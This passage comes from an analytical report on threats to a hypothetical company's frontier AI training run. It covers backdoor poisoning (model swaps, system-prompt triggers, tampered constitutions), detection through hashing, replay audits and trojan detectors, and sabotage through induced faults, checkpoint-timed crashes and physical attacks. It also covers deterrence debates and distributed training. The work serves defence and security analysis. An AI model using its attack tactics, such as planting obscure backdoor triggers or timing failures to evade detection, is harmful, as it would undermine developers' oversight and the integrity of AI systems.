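In a *model swap*, an attacker prepares a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate one. The attacker can test the substitute for as long as necessary beforehand, which someone who poisons web pages can't do. The hard part is making a substitute good enough to pass as Larkfield's model. The easiest way would probably be to steal Larkfield's weights and fine-tune them, so controls against theft also make a swap harder.

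Banerjee and Aarne worry more about swaps than about direct edits to the weights, because crude edits leave obvious signs, such as many weights set to zero or a jump in the loss.

Small edits can still do great damage. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues reversed the sign of just 25 weights in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 0.5%. Testing would reveal such a collapse, but an attacker could make the edit after testing, just before the model is deployed.

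A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and replacing it takes no skill in machine learning. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. The trigger could then be so obscure that no tester would type it, yet the backdoor would activate in every user's conversation once the prompt changed. The attacker would therefore largely avoid the usual trade-off between reach and concealment.

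Changing a system prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so it isn't model poisoning by itself, and the developer can undo it by restoring the old prompt. If the new prompt activated a planted backdoor, the backdoor would remain in the model after the old prompt was restored.

Some developers also use a document in training that describes how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. If another model writes or grades training examples according to the document, changing one paragraph can affect thousands of examples. The effect stays in the weights even after someone restores the original wording. Staff may read the official document often and notice any change to it, but the training software could be loading a different copy.

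### Where hashes and signatures help

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that reveals changes to a file, and it works as well for weights as for data. A digital signature adds proof of who approved the file. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints at each stage of development and periodically checking that the model in service matches the approved version. Ideally this check would run through the hardware, since an intruder who controls the server's software might fake the result. Larkfield could hash each checkpoint when saving it and again before loading it. If an attacker replaced a checkpoint and then crashed the run, the software would not load the replacement. The same check protects the system prompt, the graders and the document that defines intended behaviour, which are all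 small files.

These checks can show that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not that it was safe to approve. If the training code had already planted a backdoor, Larkfield would sign and protect the poisoned weights. An attacker who obtained the secret key could also sign a substitute file.

Signed software has the same weakness. Rahaman and colleagues note that a signature identifies an extension but does not limit what it does to the numbers in memory. They also ran five malware scanners on their malicious extension, and none flagged it. They acknowledge that the scanners' public rules don't cover attacks on machine-learning runtimes, so the test revealed a gap in the rules more than a failure of the scanners. A separate detector that used summary figures on timing and activity inside the model did no better than chance.

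To reduce the risk, Rahaman and colleagues suggest that developers turn off extension features they don't use and limit each remaining extension to the data it needs. But they warn that abuse is hard to recognise because legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones.

Hashes are least useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. Larkfield can use hashes to confirm that the checkpoint it loads on day 41 is the one it saved on day 40, but not that the training that produced it followed the approved procedure.

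Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording much more about each training step, which might include the weights before and after, the gradients, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect this to create serious storage problems, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose Larkfield's model has a trillion parameters and a full checkpoint is 14 terabytes. The 360 checkpoints from a 90-day run would fill about 5,000 terabytes, which is manageable for a company of that size. Saving one after each of 300,000 steps would fill 4.2 million terabytes.

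### Repeating part of the training

Larkfield could instead check the process by repeating some of it. An auditor would load a saved checkpoint, run the approved code on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Rahaman and colleagues suggest doing this for a sample of steps on an independent system. Independence matters because a compromised runtime could repeat its sabotage, and the two results would match.

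Suppose the run consists of *n* equal segments, an attacker tampered with *k* of them, and the auditor repeats *s* segments chosen at random. If repeating a tampered segment always exposes the tampering, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that none of the repeated segments was tampered with. If 5 of 100 segments were tampered with and the auditor repeats 20, this chance is about 32%, so the auditor has about a 68% chance of catching the attack. Repeating 20 segments would cost Larkfield about $86 million, a fifth of the original computing bill, and repeating 5 would cost about $22 million.

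| Tampered segments out of 100 | Chance of detection with 5 repeated | Chance of detection with 20 repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 68% |
| 13 | 51% | 96% |
| 47 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Repeating a sample of training segments works well against lengthy sabotage. The gradient noise in the image classifiers lasted for the final 13% to 47% of training, so an auditor who repeated only 5 segments would have had at least a 50% chance of including some of it. Sampling is a weak defence against an attacker who changes the weights once. It also works only if the attacker can neither predict which segments the auditor will choose nor falsify the saved checkpoints and data.

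The assumption that a repeat always exposes tampering is optimistic. If a repeat exposed it only half the time, the chance in the 68% example would fall to about 41%.

Training runs that nobody has tampered with can also produce different weights, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. In a large cluster, thousands of chips combine their results, and the order can change with network timing or when engineers replace a broken machine. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

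The auditor must therefore decide how large a difference to accept. A strict limit would raise false alarms about honest training, but sabotage could go undetected under a loose one. Engineers can reduce these differences by forcing the calculations into a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on exactly repeatable training, because auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out sabotage.

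Rounding differences would have much less time to grow if Larkfield repeated single steps instead of segments that last many hours. One step should be enough to reveal an attack like the one on the image classifiers, since its noise was far larger than ordinary rounding error. Larkfield would have to save the weights immediately before and after a number of randomly chosen steps. The checks would take little compute, but they would cover only a tiny part of the run, so they too would be better at catching long attacks than brief ones.

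A perfect match proves that the approved code and the recorded data produced these weights, but it does not reveal a backdoor that was already in either.

### Looking for backdoors in the finished model

A developer can also examine the finished model, whatever route the attacker took. The largest public effort to test how well this works was TrojAI, a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report.

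TrojAI ran a series of contests with NIST's help. Research teams received both clean models and models with planted backdoors, called trojans, and had to build software to tell them apart. The contests began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models from outside suppliers and never see the training data.

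The teams developed two main methods:

- *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had a set of reference models for comparison. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.
- *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method in the contests, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computing.

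Both methods are hard to apply to frontier language models. Larkfield has only one model of its size, so it has no reference set for weight analysis. Trigger inversion is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ triggers of just five tokens. Search methods don't have to try them all, but a trigger may also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these problems make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

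A method that works on one type of AI often fails on another, so good results on image classifiers are weak evidence that it will work on language models. Detectors can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass. Such a shortcut is worth finding because an attacker might exploit it, but finding one doesn't prove sabotage.

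Banerjee and Aarne are somewhat more hopeful about examining a model's internals, which they say can often reveal backdoors that behavioural tests miss. They recommend automated checks of both behaviour and internals at every checkpoint. This would give Larkfield an advantage over the TrojAI teams, because it could see when a suspicious feature first appeared and look up the data and code in use at the time. They warn that attackers can design backdoors to evade known detection methods.

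A developer who finds a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. TrojAI added removal contests in 2024, and the teams' methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues still describe removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. Further training can even make the problem worse. In Anthropic's work on backdoors that survive safety training, researchers trained models not to misbehave on inputs designed to provoke them. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the bad behaviour remained but was harder to find.

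If Larkfield found a backdoor, returning to a clean checkpoint would therefore be safer than trying to repair the model, despite the extra cost. If the backdoor came from the training code, Larkfield would also have to find and fix that code before restarting, or the new run would plant the backdoor again.

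## Disrupting the training process

Large training runs break down constantly without any sabotage, so training teams routinely go back to a clean checkpoint. These ordinary failures make it easier for someone to delay a run without being noticed. They have also forced developers to become good at recovering, and much of what they built to handle hardware failures also works against deliberate disruption.

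### How large runs fail on their own

Developers train most frontier models on GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, and the GPUs usually work in lockstep. Each group computes gradients for its share of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients and update the weights, and none can begin the next step until all have finished. If one chip, cable or program fails, the whole cluster stops until the software has replaced the broken part and reloaded the last checkpoint.

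Parts that rarely fail individually can stop a large cluster many times a day. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that GPUs use to exchange data, gives the example of a network link that lasts five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so among 100,000 such links the first failure should come after about 26 minutes.

Figures from Meta show what happened as its clusters grew:

| Training job | GPUs | Average time between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Share of time spent training |
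|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 14 hours | 14,000 | 44% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | Over 90% |
| A later, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 95% to 97% |
| Lockstep training at full scale | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 44% |

The OPT-175B figures are secondhand, from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) and *ReviveMoE* (2026). The Llama 3 figures come from Meta's 2024 report on that model, which lists 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days and attributes 78% of them to hardware. The figures for the two larger jobs come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta. The table's figure for the 32,000-GPU job is based on that paper's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and assumes eight GPUs per server.

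GPU-hours per failure rose about sixfold between OPT-175B and the 32,000-GPU job, so Meta's clusters became much more reliable for their size. The figure for 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, doesn't fit this trend. At the per-server failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of that size would have a failure every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they call the 18 minutes an estimate in one passage and production data in another. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites a separate estimate of about 30 minutes.

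For Larkfield's 100,000 chips, one failure every 18 to 50 minutes seems a reasonable estimate, or 29 to 80 failures a day. Checkpoints saved six hours apart would not be enough on their own, because even at one failure every 50 minutes, fewer than one six-hour stretch in a thousand would be free of failures. Larkfield can keep the six-hourly checkpoints as its long-term record, but it also needs much more frequent temporary copies to restart from.

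Training failures that give a clear signal are far easier to diagnose than those that don't. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 38,236 failures with a clear signal and 5,948 without one, across 778,135 training jobs in three months. ByteDance's engineers typically notice an error message within about a minute and find the faulty machine in 2 to 15 minutes. A job that hangs may produce no message until a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes, and engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang manually. Despite these failures, ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs training up to 97% of the time.

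Other faults slow a run without stopping it. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. In lockstep training, one slow machine holds back all the others.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption doesn't stop a run, because the faulty chip raises no error. Since the GPUs combine their gradients at every step, one wrong gradient can alter the weights throughout the cluster. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in training, notes that heavy training loads can bring out defects in chips that would pass the manufacturer's tests.

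Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, or about one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The two rates are similar, but Meta's can include only corruption that somebody noticed.

In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to numerical errors, including silent corruption, and traced all of them to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers found the faulty machine by working out which one held those parameters.

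They also built a test for suspect machines. Each machine runs the same short training job, with settings that make identical calculations give identical results, and the engineers compare the checkpoints. A machine whose checkpoint differs from the rest is probably faulty. The test can miss a chip that fails only occasionally. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find a GPU with an intermittent error.

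A saboteur could imitate a worn chip by altering the software so that it sometimes returns wrong numbers. Larkfield can test for this by running the same software on other machines and a trusted copy on the suspect machine. If the error appears on the other machines and disappears on the suspect one, the chip isn't the cause.

Even then, an honest mistake is more likely than sabotage. In one month of ByteDance's large jobs, Wan and colleagues traced 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to. Engineers' own code caused 41, and the infrastructure caused the other 21.

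### Hiding among ordinary failures

Suppose Larkfield's cluster fails 80 times a day and a saboteur causes eight more failures each day. If failures arrive at random, the daily count normally varies by about nine in either direction, so the team could not detect the sabotage from one day's count. Over 30 days, the team would expect 2,400 failures, give or take about 49, so the saboteur's extra 240 would stand out.

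That comparison works only if the normal rate is steady, and it often isn't. At Meta, faults in devices attached through PCIe, a standard connection inside computers, caused a negligible share of interruptions in one version of the job and 18% in the next. The rise was partly due to a bug in the built-in software of some storage drives. Engineers would soon lose patience with a security team that treated every such rise as an attack.

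A saboteur also needs a plausible cause for each fault. Meta left only 7 of 678 interruptions unexplained, so a long series of unexplained crashes would attract attention. But its records list only what failed, so an interruption filed under "software bug" could be the work of either a careless or a hostile programmer.

The distribution of faults can help distinguish sabotage from ordinary hardware failure. Developers quickly remove machines that fail repeatedly, so a saboteur who keeps using the same machine will lose it. Spreading the faults across many machines avoids this, but they may still occur only during the saboteur's shifts or after the saboteur's code changes, a pattern that worn hardware rarely produces. Larkfield can look for such patterns if it keeps its failure and access records in a form that staff can compare.

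### What extra failures cost

A developer who saves checkpoints rarely loses a lot of work at each failure, and one who saves them constantly spends too much time saving. The computer scientist John Young published a simple model of this trade-off in 1974. If *C* is the time it takes to save, *T* is the interval between saves and *M* is the mean time between failures, then:

share of time lost ≈ *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

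The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in failures, which on average come halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at:

best *T* = √(2*CM*)

Suppose a cluster fails every three hours, as Llama 3's did, and takes five minutes to save a checkpoint. A saboteur who caused eight extra failures a day would halve the time between failures.

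| Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time spent saving | Work lost | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes | 42 minutes | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 17% | 17% | 33% |

A saboteur has to cause some 800 failures to stretch a 90-day training run to about 103 days, and each failure is another chance to be caught. The delay grows more slowly than the number of failures because the developer responds by saving checkpoints more often.

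The model leaves out several things, some of which favour the saboteur. It ignores the time needed to restart. If each restart takes ten minutes, the loss rises by about 6 percentage points with a failure every 180 minutes and by 11 with one every 90 minutes. It also ignores the time needed to notice a failure. A hang that goes unnoticed for half an hour does more harm than a crash. The formula also becomes unreliable when the time between failures is almost as short as the time needed to save, as it might be at Larkfield.

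In the model, failures come at random, but a saboteur who knows the save schedule can crash the run just before each save and destroy the whole interval's work instead of half of it. If saves were evenly spaced and all eight extra failures were timed this way, the developer would lose at least 41% of its time, and the 90-day run would take about 116 days. Saving at unpredictable times removes most of this advantage.

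Developers can limit the damage from crashes by saving training progress more efficiently. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites an estimate that saving takes up 12% to 43% of training time, depending on the system. Wan and colleagues say that ByteDance can save after every step with an overhead below 0.9%. A team that can do this loses almost no work in a crash, and the time it still loses is mainly spent finding the fault and restarting.

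### Repeated faults

Causing repeated faults is the least noticeable way to disrupt a training run, and the damage depends largely on how long each restart takes. In Meta's tests with about 100,000 GPUs, a restart took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Even a few extra failures would badly slow training on such a cluster.

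Salpekar and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each holding a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. Once repaired, the group copies the current weights from the others and rejoins them. This cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised the productive share to 80%. A run that needs 72 days of actual training would take 90 days at 80%, but 164 days at 44%.

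Training with a varying number of groups could in principle produce a worse model. The team found no significant harm, but it tested this with 256 GPUs and extrapolated to the full cluster.

Redundancy helps at smaller scales too. Alibaba connects each server to two network switches, so a single broken switch can't cut the server off. Meta and ByteDance keep spare machines ready to replace broken ones, which at Meta's scale can save up to five minutes per restart. ByteDance also removes a whole group of suspect machines when it can't quickly identify the faulty one. This leaves some good machines idle for a while, but it works whether the fault is accidental or deliberate.

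None of these measures helps much if the fault is in software that every machine runs, because the spare machines will fail as well. The defence is to go back to an earlier version of the code and see whether the fault disappears, which ByteDance does automatically. Its engineers interrupted training 9,582 times in three months to change code or data. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that when a failure follows such a change, it is hard to tell whether the new code or a machine caused it. To save time, ByteDance holds some changes back until the next failure forces a restart. Larkfield would be safer installing sensitive changes one at a time, though this would require extra restarts.

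Finding the faulty machine quickly limits the damage from any kind of fault. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs of several hundred GPUs each, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. The test covered only hangs and didn't include attempts to mislead the tool. The tool relies on timing data from each machine, which an attacker who controls the machine might be able to falsify. Investigators also still need access records to identify the person responsible.

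### Damaged checkpoints and locked systems

Damaged checkpoints cause no delay until someone needs them. Suppose a saboteur ruins every checkpoint Larkfield saved after day 50, then crashes the run on day 60. Larkfield must repeat ten days of training at a cost of $48 million.

Hashes would reveal damage to a checkpoint if the saboteur changed the files after the software saved them, but not if the files were already damaged by then. To be sure that a checkpoint works, Larkfield has to load it and train for a few steps. ByteDance's engineers do something similar after some code changes, going back several steps and confirming that the loss curve repeats exactly. If Larkfield tested one checkpoint a day and kept a protected copy, it would lose at most about a day's training.

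An attacker might disrupt training more openly by locking the developer out of its own systems, either by encrypting the checkpoints and code, as in a ransomware attack, or by deleting the administrators' accounts. Larkfield would know within minutes, and the length of the delay would depend on what the attacker had failed to reach.

Ordinary fault tolerance is a poor defence against sabotage. ByteDance spreads its backup copies across different groups of machines so that one breakdown can't destroy them all, but an intruder with an administrator's password could delete every copy. Larkfield needs backups that no everyday account can change or erase, and at least one copy disconnected from the network. The training code, settings and records of which data the run has used need the same protection, because the weights alone aren't enough to resume the run.

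With good backups, most of the delay comes from rebuilding the systems and making sure the intruder has gone. Two weeks of this would leave $67 million of chip time idle. Restarting sooner saves money but risks a second attack through the same route.

### Cutting power and supplies

A power cut is obvious at once, and the delay normally ends when the power returns. Batteries that last only a few minutes can greatly reduce the lost work, since that is long enough to save a checkpoint. Larkfield's single grid connection is a bigger weakness. A crew can repair a cable in days, but replacing a large transformer can take a year or more because manufacturers build them to order. A second connection along another route, on-site generators, a spare transformer and training at several sites would each help.

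Cutting off the supply of replacement chips works much more slowly. *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many failures need repair by the supplier. If Larkfield lost chips at that rate and got none back, its 90-day run would take roughly three to eight days longer, provided the software could keep running with fewer chips. A modest stock of spares would cover these losses. A blockade would harm the next cluster more than the current run.

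Saboteurs can also delay future clusters through politics. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), an analysis of competition between states, suggests that a foreign power could stir up existing local anger at data centres and the electricity and water projects that serve them. Much of the opposition would be genuine, and the foreign campaign would be hard to distinguish from it. Larkfield has no engineering defence against this, and treating local residents as foreign agents would only anger more of them.

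### Physical attack

A fire, a bomb or a missile could destroy the cluster itself. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists both open options and covert ones, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up a data centre. Larkfield would notice any of these immediately but might not discover who had paid for it.

If copies of the checkpoints survive elsewhere, Larkfield keeps all the training it has completed but has nowhere to continue. The delay lasts until it can rent or build another cluster, which could take weeks if a partner has 100,000 suitable chips to spare, or years if nobody does. An advance agreement for emergency capacity is therefore as important as fences and guards. No company can protect a site against missiles by itself, so governments would have to provide that defence.

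### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists want states to use the threat of disruption to restrain one another. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone possessed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state.
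2. Its rivals will see this coming and will prefer sabotage to being dominated.
3. They are able to carry out the sabotage, with methods that range from covert interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
4. A state that expects its project to fail will therefore hold back or negotiate.

The first two steps and the last depend largely on politics. The third is a claim about how easily attackers can disrupt training and for how long.

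To disrupt a project, a rival first has to find it and recognise it as dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state might hide its project in concealed data centres or spread it across many sites, and that even a visible project may be hard to judge from outside. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, points out that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. To judge whether a project is dangerous, foreign spies would have to predict this better than the developers can, with less information.

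*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, says that rivals must detect and respond to a project within its "breakout time", the time a state would need to move secretly beyond the permitted level. A large pre-training run might give months of warning, but a small amount of post-training on an existing model might give almost none.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for capable states to see inside. They propose fully automated AI research as the threshold for sabotage, and say that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence. Their reply is convincing on whether states can find today's largest clusters, but weaker on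 whether they can tell what a cluster is being used for. It would also be less convincing if companies improved their security.

The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a state might decide that attacking American data centres was more dangerous than letting the project continue. They also doubt that an attacker could be confident of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with minor sabotage and escalate gradually, which gives the other side time to back down.

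The attacks that a state can most credibly threaten tend to cause the shortest delays. A covert cyberattack is fairly cheap and deniable, but a developer with protected backups may recover in days or weeks. Destroying clusters or chip factories could cause a much longer delay, but it could also start a war.

MIRI's central objection is that developers can recover from an attack on a training run. They monitor training closely and can return to the last good checkpoint, so they lose progress but the project continues. Malware that destroys hardware has limits too, since even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Clusters contain different equipment under different operators, who can switch the power off when they notice an attack. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but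 never stopped them. MIRI admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game may behave differently from governments.

A state may also run out of ways to sabotage training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether repeated sabotage can keep working as each side strengthens its defences and uses up its existing methods. Larkfield's software team would fix the weakness used in the first cyberattack before restarting, so the attacker would need to find a different one.

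Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold back destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on a regime they can verify. They don't claim that sabotage must stop a project for good. In their view, even a determined state would have to devote resources to protecting its clusters, which would slow its research. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

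Delaney sets the threshold for a delay that matters at six months, which is partly a judgement call, and considers the case of China trying to restrain the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The first two give a 42% chance of a six-month delay, so Delaney thinks disruption is more likely to succeed than the final figure suggests. These are one analyst's estimates, and there is no record of comparable attacks to check them against.

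A six-month delay is hard to achieve by attacking training runs. If Larkfield lost its entire run on the last day, it would need 90 days to repeat it, plus time for repairs. An attacker would have to do this twice, or destroy enough hardware that Larkfield could not simply start again.

One quantitative model estimates the effect of the second option, attacks on hardware. It starts with forecasts of computing capacity and software progress in the United States and China, removes some of the hardware, and calculates how much later each country reaches a given level of AI. In the model, a single attack that destroys even 90% of existing computing capacity has little effect, because both countries are adding new chips so quickly. Attacks on the factories that make advanced chips cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they come early, before the country has installed most of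 the chips it needs. Continuing to destroy new data centres as they open causes the longest delays.

In the model, attacks delay superintelligence by an estimated one to five years, roughly, but by no more than three if they happen in the last year before it would arrive. The victim can recover much of the loss by giving its surviving chips to its leading developer, which nearly cancels the effect of some large attacks. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites.

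The results depend heavily on the forecasts, especially the assumption that AI will greatly speed up software research. The model also assumes that the victim keeps paying for new data centres after losing the old ones. If investors refused to fund them and the government didn't step in, the delay could be longer. The model measures the delay to a country rather than a company. Larkfield itself might never recover if the government handed its remaining chips to a competitor.

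All these estimates could change if frontier training stops needing huge clusters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, cheaper hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for further advances, which would leave saboteurs no obvious target. It also warns that if developers protect themselves well against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missile strikes will be the only remaining threat, and deterrence will become dangerously unstable.

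Supporters of deterrence therefore have a reason to want developers to remain somewhat vulnerable. Delaney suggests that they should oppose raising companies to the highest security level, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Larkfield could hardly leave its cluster open to Chinese intelligence without also making sabotage easier for criminals and its own staff. The spare machines and frequent checkpoints it needs for everyday failures would also limit the damage from a foreign attack, even if nobody intended that.

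## How the architecture of training changes which attacks are feasible

Architecture here means how a developer arranges computation, data and trust, not the design of the neural network. Larkfield's single power line is a serious weakness only because all 100,000 chips depend on it. If the company spread the chips evenly over four sites, one power cut would stop only a quarter of its computing, but an intruder would have four sites to choose from.

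### Three layouts

Larkfield has the simplest layout, one cluster with one owner. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two alternatives that people often confuse. In *distributed training*, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In *decentralised training*, independent participants contribute computing power without central coordination.

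Some frontier developers already use distributed training. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, and expect more because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Decentralised runs have been much smaller. By mid-2025, start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had pre-trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. Every project still had some central point, such as a coordinating server or organisation, that a saboteur could try to attack.

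Machines can also divide the work in different ways. In *data parallelism*, as in Meta's divided cluster, each group of machines holds a full copy of the model and shares numerical updates with the others. In *pipeline parallelism*, each group holds only some of the model's layers. It passes intermediate results, called activations, to the group holding the next layers and receives gradients back from it. In some forms of reinforcement learning, participants exchange only text that their models have written. Whichever of these methods a single cluster uses, one owner controls all its machines, whereas in decentralised training a stranger may hold one of the copies or parts.

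### How the eight attacks change

An open network gives access to anyone who asks, so an attacker who joins counts as internal. No single developer owns the shared weights and updates, but tampering with them is still a direct attack because it changes the training effort itself. The table compares the three layouts using ratings that are judgements based on who can access what, since nobody has measured them.

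| Attack | One cluster | Several sites, one developer | Independent participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, direct, internal | Harder: only staff, suppliers and AI agents have access | Somewhat easier: more operators have access | Much easier: anyone can join and send poisoned updates or text |
| Poisoning, direct, external | Harder: one site to defend | Easier: more sites and links to break into | Easier, but seldom necessary, because the attacker can join |
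| Poisoning, indirect, internal | Depends on checks of suppliers' data | Little change | Easier if nobody is responsible for those checks |
| Poisoning, indirect, external | Depends on the crawler and filters | Little change | Easier if the attacker can read the corpus and filter rules |
| Disruption, direct, internal | Easier: one fault can stop every chip | Harder through one site's machines; no harder through shared code | Easy to attempt, but harder to stop the whole run |
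| Disruption, direct, external | Easier: one break-in may reach everything | Harder, unless the sites share administrator accounts | Harder: no one account controls every machine |
| Disruption, indirect, internal | Easier: one manager orders all the chips | Little change if purchasing stays central | Nearly impossible through purchasing: nobody buys for the whole network |
| Disruption, indirect, external | Easier: one power line | Harder through the power supply; easier through links between sites | Nearly impossible by cutting power; still possible through shared software |

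A single cluster also has no links between sites for an attacker to cut and no outside participants who could send it false updates.

Adding sites generally helps against disruption and hurts against poisoning, because a saboteur who wants to stop the run has to hit most of the sites, while one who wants to poison the model may need only one. If each of *n* sites has the same chance *p* of a successful break-in, and the break-ins are independent, then:

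chance that at least one site is compromised = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

chance that all are compromised = *p*ⁿ

If Larkfield has a 2% chance of losing each of its four sites, and the losses are independent, its chance of losing at least one is about 7.8% and its chance of losing all four is about one in six million. Its real chance of losing all four would be much higher, because the sites would probably run the same software and might accept the same passwords.

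The lack of a central controller also makes it harder to respond to an attack. Kryś and colleagues point out that a fully decentralised run would have no off switch. A saboteur couldn't easily stop it, but participants who discovered that the model was poisoned couldn't order the rest to return to a clean checkpoint. New machines get their instructions and information from others in the network, so they could pick up the poison when they joined.

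### What several sites protect, and what they add

A ten-day power cut at Larkfield's current site would leave $48 million of chip time idle and delay the run by ten days. If the run were split equally across four sites and the other three kept training, the same cut at one site would leave $12 million of chip time idle and delay the run by about two and a half days.

If one site drops out during lockstep training, the others have to wait. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Kryś and colleagues report that one decentralised run, INTELLECT-1, combined them only once every 38 minutes, so a short break in a link would have done little harm. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a later variant that also tolerates the failure of part of the hardware. But a site that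 sends its changes only every 50 steps gives the coordinator one combined change to inspect instead of 50 separate ones, which makes it harder to see when something went wrong.

The links between data centres also need protection. Rahman cites a design for a 10-gigawatt system of 23 data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Encryption and digital signatures can stop an intruder from reading or altering the traffic, but no company can guard thousands of kilometres of cable against physical cuts. Connecting 23 sites takes at least 22 links, and with only 22, any single cut splits the network in two. Adding one link to close a chain of sites into a ring lets the network survive any single cut.

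Each site also has its own technicians and local suppliers, and each rented site has another company's staff. Larkfield has to vet them or limit what they can change. Rahman notes that keeping all the hardware in one place makes maintenance easier and training more resilient to hardware faults, which is partly why developers prefer large clusters.

In theory, a developer could hide its chips from saboteurs by scattering them widely, which Rahman studied as a way of evading regulators. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips could escape detection by its heat or electricity use, whereas four large sites would be as visible as one. In Rahman's simulation, 2,880 of these 16-chip clusters connected over the ordinary internet could match the amount of computing used to train GPT-5. But the resulting model would be only about as good as a well-proportioned model trained at one site with 29% of that computing.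 A company racing to build the best model would be unlikely to accept that loss to hide its chips.

### Discarding outlying updates

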